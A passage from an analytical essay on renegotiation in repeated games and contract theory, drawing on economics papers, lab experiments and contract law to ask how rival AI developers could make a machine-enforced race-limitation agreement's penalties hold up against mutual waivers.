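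Safronov and Strulovici work out which payoffs can survive when the players are patient and almost always have a chance to make proposals. Each player must get more than it could guarantee itself and more than it would get from the other player's favourite outcome. In the rivals' game, B's favourite outcome gives A −1, so the second condition rules out nothing more. Any agreement that gives each rival more than 0 can survive, just as if renegotiation were impossible. Even agreements barely better than the race can survive, because a norm that deters offers of forgiveness can also deter proposals for improvement. The exception is a game in which both players have the same favourite outcome. Then no outcome could reward a player for refusing a proposal, so only the shared favourite survives.

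### When the talks fail

Miller and Watson's model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* starts from what the parties do if they cannot agree. Each period begins with a negotiation in which the players can also pay each other. If they fail to agree, nobody pays, and they play whatever the agreement's history prescribes for that case, which may be bad for both. Miller and Watson think this is realistic, citing strikes and lockouts, in which negotiators destroy value until they settle. If the players do agree, they choose the continuation with the highest joint payoff and divide the gain over disagreement in proportion to their bargaining power.

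In equilibrium, the parties always agree, so they never waste anything on a punishment. A breach still hurts the violator, which has to negotiate from a worse position. Suppose that if the parties fail to agree after a breach by A, A is supposed to keep to the limits for the period while B exceeds them. A could resist and get 0. Agreeing to cooperate instead would raise their joint payoff for the period from 2 to 4, and with equal bargaining power A would get half of the increase. Since A can fall back on the same position in every later period, it can expect an average of 1 per period after a breach, down from 2. It gains 1 once and loses the equivalent of 1 in every period that follows, so the agreement deters a breach if δ is at least 1/2. Without renegotiation, the threshold was 1/3.

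Deterrence depends heavily on bargaining power. If A had all of it, A would keep the whole increase of 2 and be no worse off after a breach than before. An even split of the benefits would then not deter A at any discount factor. The agreement would have to give A more than half from the start, so that A had something to lose. In Miller and Watson's model, B grants the waiver in return for a payment, and the size of the payment B can get determines how strong the threat is.

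### Should the past count at all?

The theories above all let the parties behave differently after a breach than they did on the first day. *Credible equilibrium* (Ismail 2022), a short preliminary draft, nearly rules this out. Ismail calls two points in a game equivalent if the same game remains to be played from each. If a party plans to behave differently at two equivalent points, its payoff must be the same at both. On this view, a threat isn't credible if carrying it out would leave the party worse off than at an equivalent point with no breach. A threat to answer a breach by defecting forever therefore fails. Ismail concludes that the only credible equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect in every period, however patient they are.

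This rules out penance too, although the injured party profits from it. The condition applies to every party whose behaviour changes, and a violator doing penance is worse off than if it had never cheated. The condition seems too strict, since the punishment is meant to hurt the violator, who submits because refusing would leave it even worse off. Ismail's intuition is about punishers who harm themselves, so it is a good reason to doubt the grim trigger but not penance.

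Farrell and Maskin had already answered the general position that the past has no influence by noting that, if it were true, no threat could work. They put that position at one end of a scale and Nash equilibrium at the other, because Nash equilibrium allows a party to respond to an unexpected move by acting against its own interest. Subgame-perfect equilibrium and weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium lie in between. Theory alone can't establish where real people fall on this scale.

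### What students did after somebody cheated

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested this with 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University. Pairs of students played a two-period pricing game, though the instructions used neutral labels and did not mention prices. In the first period, each player earned 60 if both chose a high price. A player who undercut a high price with a medium one earned 114, while the other lost 24.

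The second period represented the rest of a long relationship. In that period, each player earned 120 if both chose high prices, 90 if both chose medium prices and 30 if both chose low prices, and neither could gain by changing only their own price. Undercutting in the first period gained a player 54, so the threat of switching from high to medium prices, which would reduce the violator's payoff by 30, was too mild. Only a switch to low prices was harsh enough, and it would reduce each player's payoff by 90.

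Cooper and Kühn designed the game as a clear test of the theory. The theory predicts that, as in Ray's two-round game, players who can talk before the second period will settle on that period's best outcome whatever happened in the first, so nobody will keep an agreement to set high prices.

The students played 20 rounds, each with a new partner, and could not communicate in the first ten. By the tenth, 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period. From round 11, one group of 64 continued without communication, and its members moved steadily towards choosing the low price every time. The other four groups could send messages:

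| Communication from round 11 | Students | High prices in the first period | Victims who chose the high price after a breach | Average gain from cheating in late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages about the first period | 68 | Rose, then almost disappeared | 9% | 36 |
| Fixed messages about both periods | 74 | Rose, then fell to 12% | 33% | 43 |
| Free chat before the first period | 64 | Dipped, then recovered to 72% | 45% | 12 |
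| Free chat before each period | 76 | High and steady | 65% | 35 |

Being able to talk after a breach did not reduce cooperation. Students who could do so set high prices more often than any other group, and significantly more often (at the 1 per cent level) than those who could chat only at the start.

Yet the theory was largely right about forgiveness. After one player cheated, at least one of the two proposed returning to high prices in 89 per cent of the conversations. With such a proposal, 64 per cent of pairs returned to high prices, compared with 14 per cent without one. Forgiveness also became more common with experience. In the last five rounds, 75 per cent of victims who could talk after the breach chose the high price, compared with 39 per cent of those who could not.

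Students forgave often enough to make cheating profitable. A student who kept to the agreement could expect 180 over the two periods. One who cheated got 234 if forgiven and 144 if both students then set low prices, so cheating earned more on average if the chance of forgiveness was above 40 per cent.

Cooper and Kühn argue that most students still kept their word because the second chat let victims tell the cheats off. Seventy-three per cent of victims did so, often rudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Talking therefore weakened one punishment but gave victims another that they could use at almost no loss to themselves.

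The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 students in the group, 56 never received a reprimand, and they broke only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 per cent, and 52 per cent after being reprimanded, so the reprimands did not reform them. Cooper and Kühn infer that the 56 behaved well because they feared a reprimand, but they call this an educated guess. The grouping is also partly circular, since students were usually reprimanded for cheating. Many of the 56 may have been people who keep agreements anyway.

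Some students also seem to have punished at their own expense. A victim who chose the low price gave up 64 or 90 points (about 50 to 70 cents) compared with a return to high prices, depending on what the cheat did. But not every victim who avoided the high price wanted revenge. A player who set a high price when the other did not got only 4 points, so a victim who no longer trusted the cheat had good reason to avoid that risk. Conversation can overcome such distrust, which may be part of why victims who could talk again looked more forgiving.

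Threats worked when they were harsh enough. Among students who could chat only at the start, receiving an explicit threat of low prices reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Students with fixed messages threatened each other more often, but nine in ten of their threats were to switch to medium prices, and 65 per cent of those who received a threat cheated anyway. Students who could chat before each period explicitly threatened low prices in under 2 per cent of their opening conversations, compared with 14 per cent for those who could chat only at the start. Perhaps the students who could chat again sensed that they would not carry out the threat.

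Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, did find the harm that the theory predicts. Their subjects also played a two-stage game. Messages sent before the game increased cooperation when the players could not talk again, but the increase was significantly smaller when they could also talk between the stages. Cooper and Kühn suggest that results differ because players in a similar experiment, which Andersson and Wengström reported in 2010, had to choose from a limited set of messages, so a victim could not express anger.

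Cooper and Kühn tried a restricted version themselves. They let students limited to fixed messages send one more after the first period, and this neither raised nor lowered cooperation. This is weak evidence that the extra message was harmless, because cooperation in the comparison group was already collapsing and had little further to fall. Together, the experiments suggest that a chance to renegotiate weakens threats, but that free conversation can more than make up for this if people mind being told off.

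People may also be lenient when they have reason to doubt that a breach occurred. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) varied how well players could observe each other's past actions. Subjects sustained cooperation whether they saw those actions exactly or only through noisy signals, but their strategies were more lenient when the signals were noisy, which limited the damage from the noise. This suggests that when monitoring is imperfect, overlooking some apparent breaches need not destroy cooperation.

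### From students to governments

Of the student pairs who could talk after a breach, including those in which nobody suggested returning to high prices, just under 60 per cent did return to them together. If the rivals in a race agreement forgave as often, the threat of permanent defection would deter a breach only if δ was at least about 0.55, instead of 1/3. Patient rivals would still comply, but the threshold rises quickly as forgiveness becomes more likely, and the students were becoming more forgiving as they gained experience.

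A government would lose much more than 70 cents by carrying out a mutual-harm punishment, which should make it more willing to forgive. But it would also have reasons to punish that the students lacked, because it will face the same rival again, with others watching. The students met a new, anonymous partner in every round, so a victim could not benefit later from a reputation for toughness or from teaching the cheat a lesson. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, so the students' rate of forgiveness is a poor estimate of a government's.

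The effect of reprimands probably carries over least. Cooper and Kühn doubt that it would be as strong even among business managers, who decide in groups and may feel more responsible to colleagues than to somebody in another firm. They add that people who think lying is immoral don't apply that rule to poker, and that managers may see breaking an agreement in the same way. A selection process that favours ruthless people could also produce a higher share of cheats than 20 in 76. All three cautions seem to apply at least as strongly to officials who negotiate with a foreign rival. If those officials forgave as readily as the students but cared less about being reprimanded, they would gain from a breach and have little reason to avoid one.

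## What changes when a court or a machine enforces the terms?

When a court or a machine enforces an agreement, the injured party doesn't have to punish a breach itself, but the two parties can still agree to waive the punishment. Contract theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for buyers and sellers who rely on a court. In their models, a party deciding whether to break a contract considers what it will be left with after any renegotiation, which can differ greatly from the outcome under the written penalty.

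### A contract that both sides can rewrite

Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 article *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* sets out a standard model, which Kultti (2005) goes through in the lecture notes *FDPE IO-THEORY PART 2*. A buyer and a seller sign a contract for one unit of a good. Each then makes an investment that is useful only if they trade. The seller might adapt its factory to produce the good more cheaply, and the buyer might train staff to use it. They learn the good's value to the buyer, *v*, and the seller's cost of producing it, *c*, only after they have invested. Trade is efficient if *v* is at least *c*.

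Both parties can observe *v*, *c* and each other's investments, but they can't prove them to a court, and the circumstances are too complicated to describe in advance. The court sees only whether they traded, how much money changed hands and what messages they sent. The simplest contract therefore sets two prices, *p*<sub>1</sub> if they trade and *p*<sub>0</sub> if they don't. They trade only if the seller delivers and the buyer accepts. The seller is willing if *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> covers its cost, and the buyer is willing if *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> is no more than the good is worth to it.

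After learning *v* and *c*, the parties can send each other messages proposing new prices, and they can rescind the old contract and write a new one if both agree. Either party can refuse to trade, in which case the buyer pays *p*<sub>0</sub>, and either can ignore a proposal that would leave it worse off.

Suppose the contract sets a price of 50 if the parties trade and 0 if they don't. The good turns out to be worth 100 to the buyer and to cost the seller 60 to produce. The seller won't deliver at 50, so the parties would lose a joint gain of 40 without a new price. The buyer waits until the last moment at which a message can still arrive, then offers 60. The seller accepts because it does no worse than by refusing. The buyer can ignore any request for more than 60.

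With two possible values and two possible costs, the contract leads to these results:

| Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Result | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | They trade on the original terms | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | The buyer raises the price to the seller's cost | 60 |
| 40 | 30 | The seller lowers the price to the buyer's value | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | They do not trade | 0 |

Renegotiation leads the parties to trade exactly when they should, but it distorts their earlier decisions about how much to invest. Suppose the four rows are equally likely, and the seller can reduce its cost by 5 in all of them. The saving matters only in the three rows with trade, so it is worth 3.75 on average. But in the second row the buyer would then need to offer only 55, and would keep the whole saving. The seller benefits in only two rows and gains 2.50 on average. If the investment costs 3, the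 seller won't make it, although the parties would jointly gain from it.

The buyer has the same problem in the third row, where the seller raises the price by as much as the buyer's investment raises the good's value. A different contract price can help one party but not both. The seller gets the full return on its investment at a price of 60 or more, and the buyer does at a price of 40 or less.

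Hart and Moore prove under fairly general conditions that both parties invest too little, even if the contract ties prices to messages that a court can verify. Kultti lists the exceptions, which are that only one party has an investment to make, that the value always exceeds the cost, or that neither the value nor the cost is random.

Hart and Moore's subject is trade and investment, so any use of their model for deterrence is an inference. The two problems are similar because a rival that keeps to the limits, like a party that invests, gives something up now for a benefit that depends on which terms will apply later. But Hart and Moore's court can't verify the investments, whereas the rivals install monitoring software so that the machine can detect a breach. If a court could verify the seller's effort, the parties could write it into the contract, as Schmitz (2001) points out in a survey,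 *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*. Good monitoring would therefore remove the cause of underinvestment in this model, but it would not stop the parties from replacing an outcome that both dislike, such as a mutual-harm punishment.

### Threats that the parties expect to renegotiate

A contract can discourage a breach by prescribing a terrible outcome in response. If this works, the outcome never happens, and theorists call it "off the path" of play. Most of them used to assume that the parties would accept the outcome if a breach did occur. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) ask why the parties would accept it when they could discard the contract and agree on something both prefer.

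Some economists model renegotiation as a process that turns each prescribed outcome into a final one. They assume that the parties can predict the final outcome, that it is efficient, and that it leaves nobody worse off, because any party can insist on the prescribed outcome. The prescribed outcome therefore still matters as the parties' fallback in the negotiations. The contract's designer has to choose fallbacks whose renegotiated results give the parties the right incentives.

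How the parties renegotiate matters as much as whether they do. In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, someone has to choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, and the contract is meant to lead to *a*. Outcome *b* is bad for everyone. If the parties would replace *b* with *a*, the choice makes no difference. But if they would replace *b* with a third outcome, *c*, which the chooser prefers to *a*, the chooser will pick *b* to get *c*.

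Their main example is another sale. A seller owns a good that is worth 40 to the buyer, or 100 if the seller first spends 40 on improving it. (The numbers are chosen here to fit their conditions.) The improvement adds 60 and costs 40, so the seller ought to make it. The contract sets a price of 99 and lets the buyer refuse the good and pay nothing. If they could not renegotiate, the contract would work well, because the buyer would accept the good only if the seller had improved it.

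But the buyer can refuse the improved good too, and then negotiate. If the buyer and seller split the gains from trade equally, the price is 50 for an improved good and 20 for an unimproved one. Spending 40 would raise the seller's revenue by only 30, so she doesn't do it. Maskin and Moore prove that no other contract could do better, as long as both parties are indifferent to risk and split any gains equally. The seller can never recover more than "fifty cents of every dollar" by which she benefits the buyer. Maskin and Moore conclude that in settings like this, renegotiation does damage mainly by making punishments ineffective.

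The seller's spending in this example is a cooperative investment, meaning that it directly benefits the other party. In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, Hausch and Che (1999) find that if investments are purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they do no better with a contract than without one. Schmitz explains that a contract can usually motivate a seller by giving her a fallback that improves when she invests. But a cooperative investment improves only the buyer's fallback, which makes the buyer a tougher negotiator.

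Restraint in an AI race resembles a cooperative investment, because much of its benefit goes to the other side. Hausch and Che's result concerns investments that the parties cannot prove to a court, so it does not show that a race agreement is worthless. The result also depends on what courts do. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (1999) compares several ways of calculating damages for breach, and the best of them leads to efficient investment if the parties can renegotiate afterwards.

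In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran an experiment on cooperative investments with 490 participants. Contracts that gave one party an option to trade at a set price increased investment significantly compared with no contract, although standard theory predicts no effect if the parties can renegotiate. As with Cooper and Kühn's students, renegotiation seems to undo earlier agreements less completely than the theory predicts.

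### Choosing the fallback

Several theorists replied that the parties can benefit from renegotiation if they plan for it. Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion (1994) argue in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* that parties can typically achieve efficient investment if the first contract controls both the default terms that apply if talks fail and who has the bargaining power.

Their idea is easiest to see in the example with four equally likely rows. Suppose the court can force the seller to deliver, the default terms require delivery with probability 3/4 for a fixed payment, and the buyer has all the bargaining power in any renegotiation. The seller then ends up with its default payoff. A cost reduction of 5 raises that payoff by 3/4 of 5, or 3.75, which is what the reduction is worth to the two parties together. The buyer gets everything else, so it also gets the full return on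 its own investment. Both therefore invest efficiently, and they still renegotiate afterwards so that they trade only when they should.

Hart and Moore had ruled this out by assuming that a court could not order the parties to trade. Schmitz considers that assumption crucial to their result and notes that hardly anybody else in this literature makes it.

A contract can weaken a party's bargaining position indirectly, by making delay expensive for that party. Dewatripont and colleagues propose penalties for delay or, equivalently, a deposit that one party hands over and gets back without interest when the parties settle. That party loses interest every day the talks continue, so it is keen to reach a deal.

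*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) assumes even less, only that the court can verify whether the seller delivered, so that the buyer can't block the trade and blame the seller. The contract then gives the seller an option to deliver at a set price. *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), another set of lecture notes, explains why this works when the buyer gets all the gains from renegotiation. The seller's payoff depends on its own cost and the option price, but not on the good's value to the buyer, so the buyer gets the full return on its investment. The seller invests too little if the option price is very low and too much if it is very high, so some price in between must lead it to invest the right amount. In the example, that price is 57.50, at which the cost reduction is again worth 3.75 to the seller.

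Designing the renegotiation faces a serious objection. Giving one party all the bargaining power means letting it make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Schmitz questions whether the parties would stop bargaining if that offer were refused. A refusal leaves both with an inefficient outcome, which they would again want to renegotiate. Anyone who believes they would stop there has little reason to doubt that they would also accept a harsh penalty in the original contract. Maskin and Moore add that Dewatripont and colleagues do not consider what happens if the parties abandon the contract along with its rules for renegotiating. The reply is therefore stronger on default terms than on bargaining power, because a court can enforce the default terms without anybody's help.

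Maskin and Moore instead suggest bringing in a third party who can receive money. In their example, the seller announces whether she has improved the good. If she says no, the price is 40. If she says yes, the buyer can either pay 100 or challenge her. A challenge cancels the sale, and the buyer must pay the third party a fee. With the numbers above, a fee of 65 works. After a challenge, the buyer and seller still renegotiate the sale and split the value of the good, but the buyer doesn't get the fee back.

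If the good is improved, the buyer breaks even by paying 100 and loses 15 by challenging, so he pays. If it isn't, he loses 60 by paying 100 and 45 by challenging, so he challenges. A seller who lies gets 20 instead of the 40 she would have gotten by being honest. Improving the good therefore raises her revenue from 40 to 100, which easily covers her cost.

The weakness is that the buyer and seller might collude to keep the fee from the third party. Maskin and Moore mention this possibility but leave open whether a contract can prevent it.

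### How much of a penalty survives bargaining?

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for penalties. The formula is an illustration, not a published result, but it uses the assumptions of Maskin and Moore's examples.

Suppose one party has breached, and the enforcer is about to apply the default terms. Compared with a free waiver, these terms would leave the violator worse off by *L*<sub>1</sub> and the other party worse off by *L*<sub>2</sub>, which is negative if the other party would gain. Revising the terms costs the parties *k* in total, for example in time and legal fees. Cancelling the penalty therefore gives them a surplus of *L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> − *k* to divide.

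If this surplus is zero or negative, they leave the default terms alone and the violator loses *L*<sub>1</sub>. If it is positive, they revise the terms, and the violator gets a share β of the surplus, which reflects its bargaining power. Its final loss is then

*L*<sub>1</sub> − β(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> − *k*).

The formula requires that the parties can make side payments and that they bargain efficiently, meaning that they never miss a deal that would benefit both. They must also know how much the penalty would harm each of them and be able to act before the harm is done.

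With equal bargaining power (β = 1/2) and free revision (*k* = 0), penalties that cost the violator the same on paper have very different effects:

| Default terms after a breach | *L*<sub>1</sub> | *L*<sub>2</sub> | Violator's final loss | Other party's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shutdown that costs each side 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The machine destroys the violator's deposit of 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
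| The violator pays the other party a fine of 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| A shutdown that costs the other party twice as much | 10 | 20 | −5 | 5 |

The first shutdown has no deterrent effect, because both parties want to avoid it equally and neither can charge the other for signing a revision. Making the shutdown ten times as painful for both would not change this. The machine in the race agreement has the same defect if the rivals would suffer equally from a renewed race.

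The destroyed deposit is better. The other party loses nothing if the machine destroys the money, so that party can demand payment for saving it. The two parties settle on 5, half of what the violator would have lost.

The fine survives in full because it only moves money from one party to the other. Cancelling it would create no surplus to bargain over, so the result doesn't depend on the parties' bargaining power. Baliga and Evans's objection to fines, that a violator could refuse to pay, doesn't apply if the enforcer already holds the money. Adding the first shutdown to the fine would make the penalty look twice as severe, but the violator would still lose only 10.

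In the last row, the violator profits from its breach because the other party, which would lose more from a shutdown, pays 5 to stop it. With equal bargaining power and free revision, this happens whenever *L*<sub>2</sub> exceeds *L*<sub>1</sub>. The danger seems real for rivals of unequal strength. A leading developer with less to fear from a renewed race than its rival could breach the limits and then charge for restoring them. A symmetrical penalty, such as lifting the limits on both sides, can therefore favour the stronger party.

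Bargaining power matters for every penalty in the table except the fine. If the injured party had all the bargaining power, the violator would lose the full 10 even from the first shutdown. But the injured party would then have to convince the violator that it would endure the shutdown rather than accept a lower price, which is the "or-leave-it" problem again. If the violator had all the bargaining power, the destroyed deposit would cost it nothing. The formula also gives the same payments for buying a rival out of penance as before, which are 1, 2 or 3 depending on who has the bargaining power.

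Making the terms costly to revise helps deter violations. In the first shutdown, a revision cost of 10 leaves the violator with a loss of 5, and at a cost of 20 or more the parties don't revise at all. But the parties face the same cost when they want to correct a mistake.

These results also depend on whether the parties can make side payments. Without them, the parties cancel a penalty only if both want to. The violator still loses nothing from the first shutdown, but it now loses the full 10 from the deposit if the other party has even a slight reason not to sign. The breach in the last row brings no reward because the other party cannot pay one. Governments rarely pay each other cash for forgiveness, but they can trade concessions on other subjects, so it would be unwise to assume that side payments are impossible.

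If the fine goes to a third party, the violator's loss depends on who must agree to cancel it. If the violator and the injured party can cancel it by themselves, the result is the same as with a destroyed deposit, and the violator loses 5. If the third party must also agree, cancelling the fine creates no surplus for the three to share, so the violator loses 10.

Real bargaining is less efficient and less predictable than the formula assumes. Maskin and Moore observe that inefficient renegotiation would make the designer's task easier, because a breach would then hurt the parties more. Uncertainty about the result can have the same effect if the parties dislike risk. For penalties that hurt both sides, the formula is therefore closer to the designer's worst case than to a prediction of what will happen.

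### Penalties that take effect before anyone can sign

The parties can only bargain away harm that has not yet happened. If the machine destroys the deposit the instant it detects a breach, the violator loses all 10, and no later agreement can bring the money back. With a shutdown, the parties can cancel only the part of the harm that remains when they reach a deal. Suppose the shutdown costs each side 1 a day for ten days, and the parties need three days to agree to cancel it. The violator then loses 3 even if it pays nothing for the waiver.

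Maskin and Moore rely on speed in one version of their contract. If the parties dislike risk, the contract can punish them with a random payment from one to the other. Beforehand, both would rather avoid the gamble, but a mechanical device draws the result immediately, so they have no time to call it off. Once they know the result, one of them has won and won't agree to undo it. (The two disagreed about whether this was practicable.)

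In *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*, Göller describes a general result of this kind, which he attributes to Joel Watson's 2007 work. The parties first make announcements that determine what the contract prescribes, and then they trade. They can achieve the most if they cannot renegotiate at all, less if they can renegotiate before the announcements, and least if they can do so afterwards. By analogy, a right to revise would do the most damage if rivals could use it after the machine finds a breach but before the penalty.

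The drawback of speed is that an irreversible penalty stands even if the monitoring software made a mistake. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) propose a way to deter renegotiation that doesn't depend on acting before people can respond. They consider an employer who ties a worker's pay to results to encourage effort. Once the worker has made the effort, the risk in that pay serves no purpose, and both would prefer to switch to a fixed wage. But a worker who expects the switch has no reason to make the effort.

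Their solution is to make the employer lose by offering to renegotiate. Before the worker responds to an offer, she can report it privately to a computer program. The program tosses a coin to decide whether her existing terms get better or worse, and tells only her the result. She accepts the employer's offer only if her existing terms have become worse. The employer can't see whether she reported the offer or how the coin fell, and on average he would lose by making an offer, so he doesn't make one. Attar and colleagues show that a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared public ledger, could do this without a trusted intermediary.

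This resembles Safronov and Strulovici's norm, which rewarded a party for refusing a waiver, except that software now provides the reward. It is unclear whether the scheme would work for a race agreement. In the main model, the employer doesn't know how hard the worker tried and always makes the offers, whereas after a detected breach both rivals know what happened and either could propose a waiver. The scheme also requires that no revision takes effect until the party that received the offer has had a chance to report it, so the rivals can remove its protection if they can jointly remove that delay from the software.

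## Can parties give up their power to revise an agreement?

The most direct remedy is for the parties to promise at the outset never to waive a punishment. Dewatripont and Maskin explain in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* why parties might want to do this. If they can write a complete contract, the chance to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have included any later improvement in the original contract. But a promise not to revise is itself a term of the agreement, so the parties may be able to revise it too.

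### A clause against changing the clauses

Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* in 1919. "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," he wrote, and they may also unmake a clause that forbids changes. An agreement to vary a contract is itself a contract, so it overrides any conflicting term in the earlier one. Courts in Australia and Canada have taken the same view, and German law applies a similar principle.

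English law now differs, but less than it might seem. In 2012 a company called Rock Advertising owed more than £12,000 for office space in London. Its director claimed to have agreed a new payment schedule by telephone with the landlord's credit controller, but the contract required any variation to be in writing and signed for both sides. The landlord locked the company out and sued. The trial judge found that the two had agreed on the new schedule but held that their agreement had no effect. The Court of Appeal disagreed because, in its view, they had also agreed to dispense with the requirement for signed writing. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court sided with the trial judge.

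Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, argued that parties are free until they make a contract, and afterwards only as far as the contract allows. Lord Briggs reached the same result but thought it conceptually impossible for parties to impose a rule on themselves that they could not later abandon together. They disagreed only about whether the parties could drop the clause without putting it in writing. Lord Briggs noted that nobody doubts a written variation can remove it. So even under the stricter English rule, two parties who want to waive a punishment need only sign a written variation.

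Treaties are no harder to undo. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 54 lets them end it "at any time" if all of them consent. A treaty can prescribe its own procedure for amendments, but the same states can replace the whole treaty with a new one.

The Convention does protect outsiders. If a treaty gives a right to a state that is not a party, the parties cannot revoke that right without the state's consent if they intended it to be irrevocable. Two members of a larger treaty also cannot modify it between themselves in a way that affects the other members' rights. Under these rules, two parties cannot bind themselves against their own later agreement, but they can give another state the power to block revisions that affect its rights.

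### Should courts enforce a promise not to renegotiate?

Some economists have asked why the law could not go further in letting parties give up their power to revise an agreement. The answer matters a great deal in contract theory. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, shows this with an example in which a research unit tries to produce an innovation for a customer. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance, so the contract lets the unit present a technique when it has one. The customer can then either accept it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. The contract bans any other trade between them.

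If the ban on renegotiation holds, the parties can give the unit whatever incentive they think best. If it doesn't, the customer can refuse a useful innovation and then bargain for it, like the buyer in Maskin and Moore's example, so no contract can guarantee the unit more than half of the innovation's value.

Tirole cites an even starker result by Ilya Segal, in which a buyer and a seller could trade any of many goods, only one of which will turn out to be worth trading. A contract leads to the ideal outcome if they cannot renegotiate, but it is hardly better than no contract if they can.

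Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, find it odd to assume that people rational enough to work out the effects of renegotiation cannot prevent it. They suggest that the parties could register their contract publicly and make any second contract between them invalid. The contract would also include a penalty clause, under which a party could collect a large fine by producing evidence that the other had tried to recontract.

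Suppose A has breached in the rivals' game and permanent defection is about to follow. At δ = 0.9, a waiver is worth 20 to B. If the fine is more than 20, B gains more by reporting A's proposal than by accepting it, so A won't propose a waiver. Like the reward for turning down a bribe in Safronov and Strulovici's model, the fine gives the injured party a reason to reject the waiver. Because the fine is a transfer between the two parties, it also survives renegotiation.

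The weak point is that A has to make an offer that B can prove, and careful negotiators may avoid making one. Oliver Hart raised another objection, which Maskin and Tirole report. Suppose a buyer and a seller want to trade more than their contract allows. The seller can sell the extra goods to a middleman, who sells them on to the buyer. Each of these contracts is the first between the people who sign it, so a rule against second contracts doesn't apply. Maskin and Tirole reply that the original contract could also ban trade with third parties. Such a ban would block harmless business, so they would apply it only as a punishment after somebody has departed from the agreed plan.

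Tirole presents the wider dispute as a dialogue between two imaginary theorists. The sceptic doubts that a court would enforce a ban on renegotiation, because by the time a case reaches court, the new deal benefits everyone who signed it. The sceptic adds that the court would struggle to tell a forbidden renegotiation from a desirable new trade that was unforeseen. The other theorist replies that courts send people to prison, although this is also inefficient once the crime is over, and argues that if courts can build a reputation for enforcing contracts, they could also build one for enforcing bans on renegotiation.

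The comparison with prison seems right but limited, because the state imposes a prison sentence and the convict and victim usually can't cancel it between them. A contract has no such outsider unless the parties bring one in. The sceptic's last point is also hard to answer, because the ban works only if there is a single court system or if every other court and arbitrator refuses to enforce a rival agreement. Two governments have no court above them that could enforce the ban, and either could help the other set up a new agreement elsewhere.

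Hart and John Moore defended the sceptical side in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1998), which responds to Maskin and Tirole's criticisms with a new model. According to Tirole, the version published a year later gives an example of a contract that is worthless if the parties can renegotiate but achieves the ideal outcome if they can't. The example shows how much depends on the assumption that parties can renegotiate, but not that the assumption is true. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is pervasive in practice, but object that nobody has explained it with a theory of rational behaviour. They suspect the explanation lies in the limits of people's rationality.

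Hart and Moore themselves later took a less absolute position. In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004), they treat a contract as a list of possible outcomes. The parties commit not to consider outcomes that are not on the list, but they bargain freely over those that are. A race agreement of this kind would leave waivers off the list and still let the rivals adjust, say, the level of the limits. But it would need a way to stop the rivals from adding to the list, which requires the same power to commit that the sceptics doubted.

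### A penalty that can survive without a ban

Maskin and Tirole also offer a solution for parties who cannot rule out renegotiation. In one of their mechanisms, a party that makes a false accusation has to pay a fine to an outsider. But parties who can renegotiate will write a new contract and split the money instead. So Maskin and Tirole replace the fine with a lottery between the two parties. The lottery is worth nothing to the party that receives the payment, but to the party that has to pay, who dislikes risk, it is as bad as a large certain loss.

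The parties would still want to call off the lottery. But if they have equal bargaining power, half of its penalty remains after bargaining, by the same formula as for a deposit that the machine is about to destroy. They can make the lottery large enough that half the penalty is sufficient.

Hart pointed out that the accuser might buy insurance against the lottery from an outsider. Maskin and Tirole answered that the parties could keep the details of the randomising program secret. A more practical difficulty is that their proof puts no limit on what the parties can pay. Real companies can go bankrupt, and it is hard to imagine a government honouring a bet after a ruinous loss.

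### Making revision slow or expensive

Parties who cannot forbid revision can still make it harder. The simplest obstacle is delay, which Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky built into a model of a buyer and a seller in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (1992). Replacing a bad outcome takes time, and the parties lose something while they wait. The threat of that loss can support contracts that would fail if the parties could renegotiate instantly.

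A waiting period would do the same for the rivals. Suppose the software accepts any revision that both sign, but only puts it into effect one period later. If A breaches, both rivals race for at least one period, even if they sign a waiver immediately. This punishment deters a breach if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as if the rivals could not renegotiate. Without the delay, they would waive the punishment before it began.

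The waiting period works because B's interests change when A breaches. Before the breach, B has no reason to sign a pardon for A, and a pardon signed afterwards takes effect too late to prevent the first period of punishment. The delay must also apply to any attempt to shorten or remove it, or the rivals could cancel it first.

Expense is a less absolute barrier to revision than lack of time. Schwartz and Watson's *Economic and Legal Aspects of Costly Recontracting* (2000) treats revision as possible but costly. By the formula for the surviving penalty, a high enough cost makes the parties leave the punishment alone. But the cost has to be a loss to the parties combined. If the agreement makes A pay B a fee for every revision, the fee only moves money between them, and they can allow for it when they set the price of the waiver. If the fee goes to an outsider, they have a reason to hide the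 revision from that outsider.

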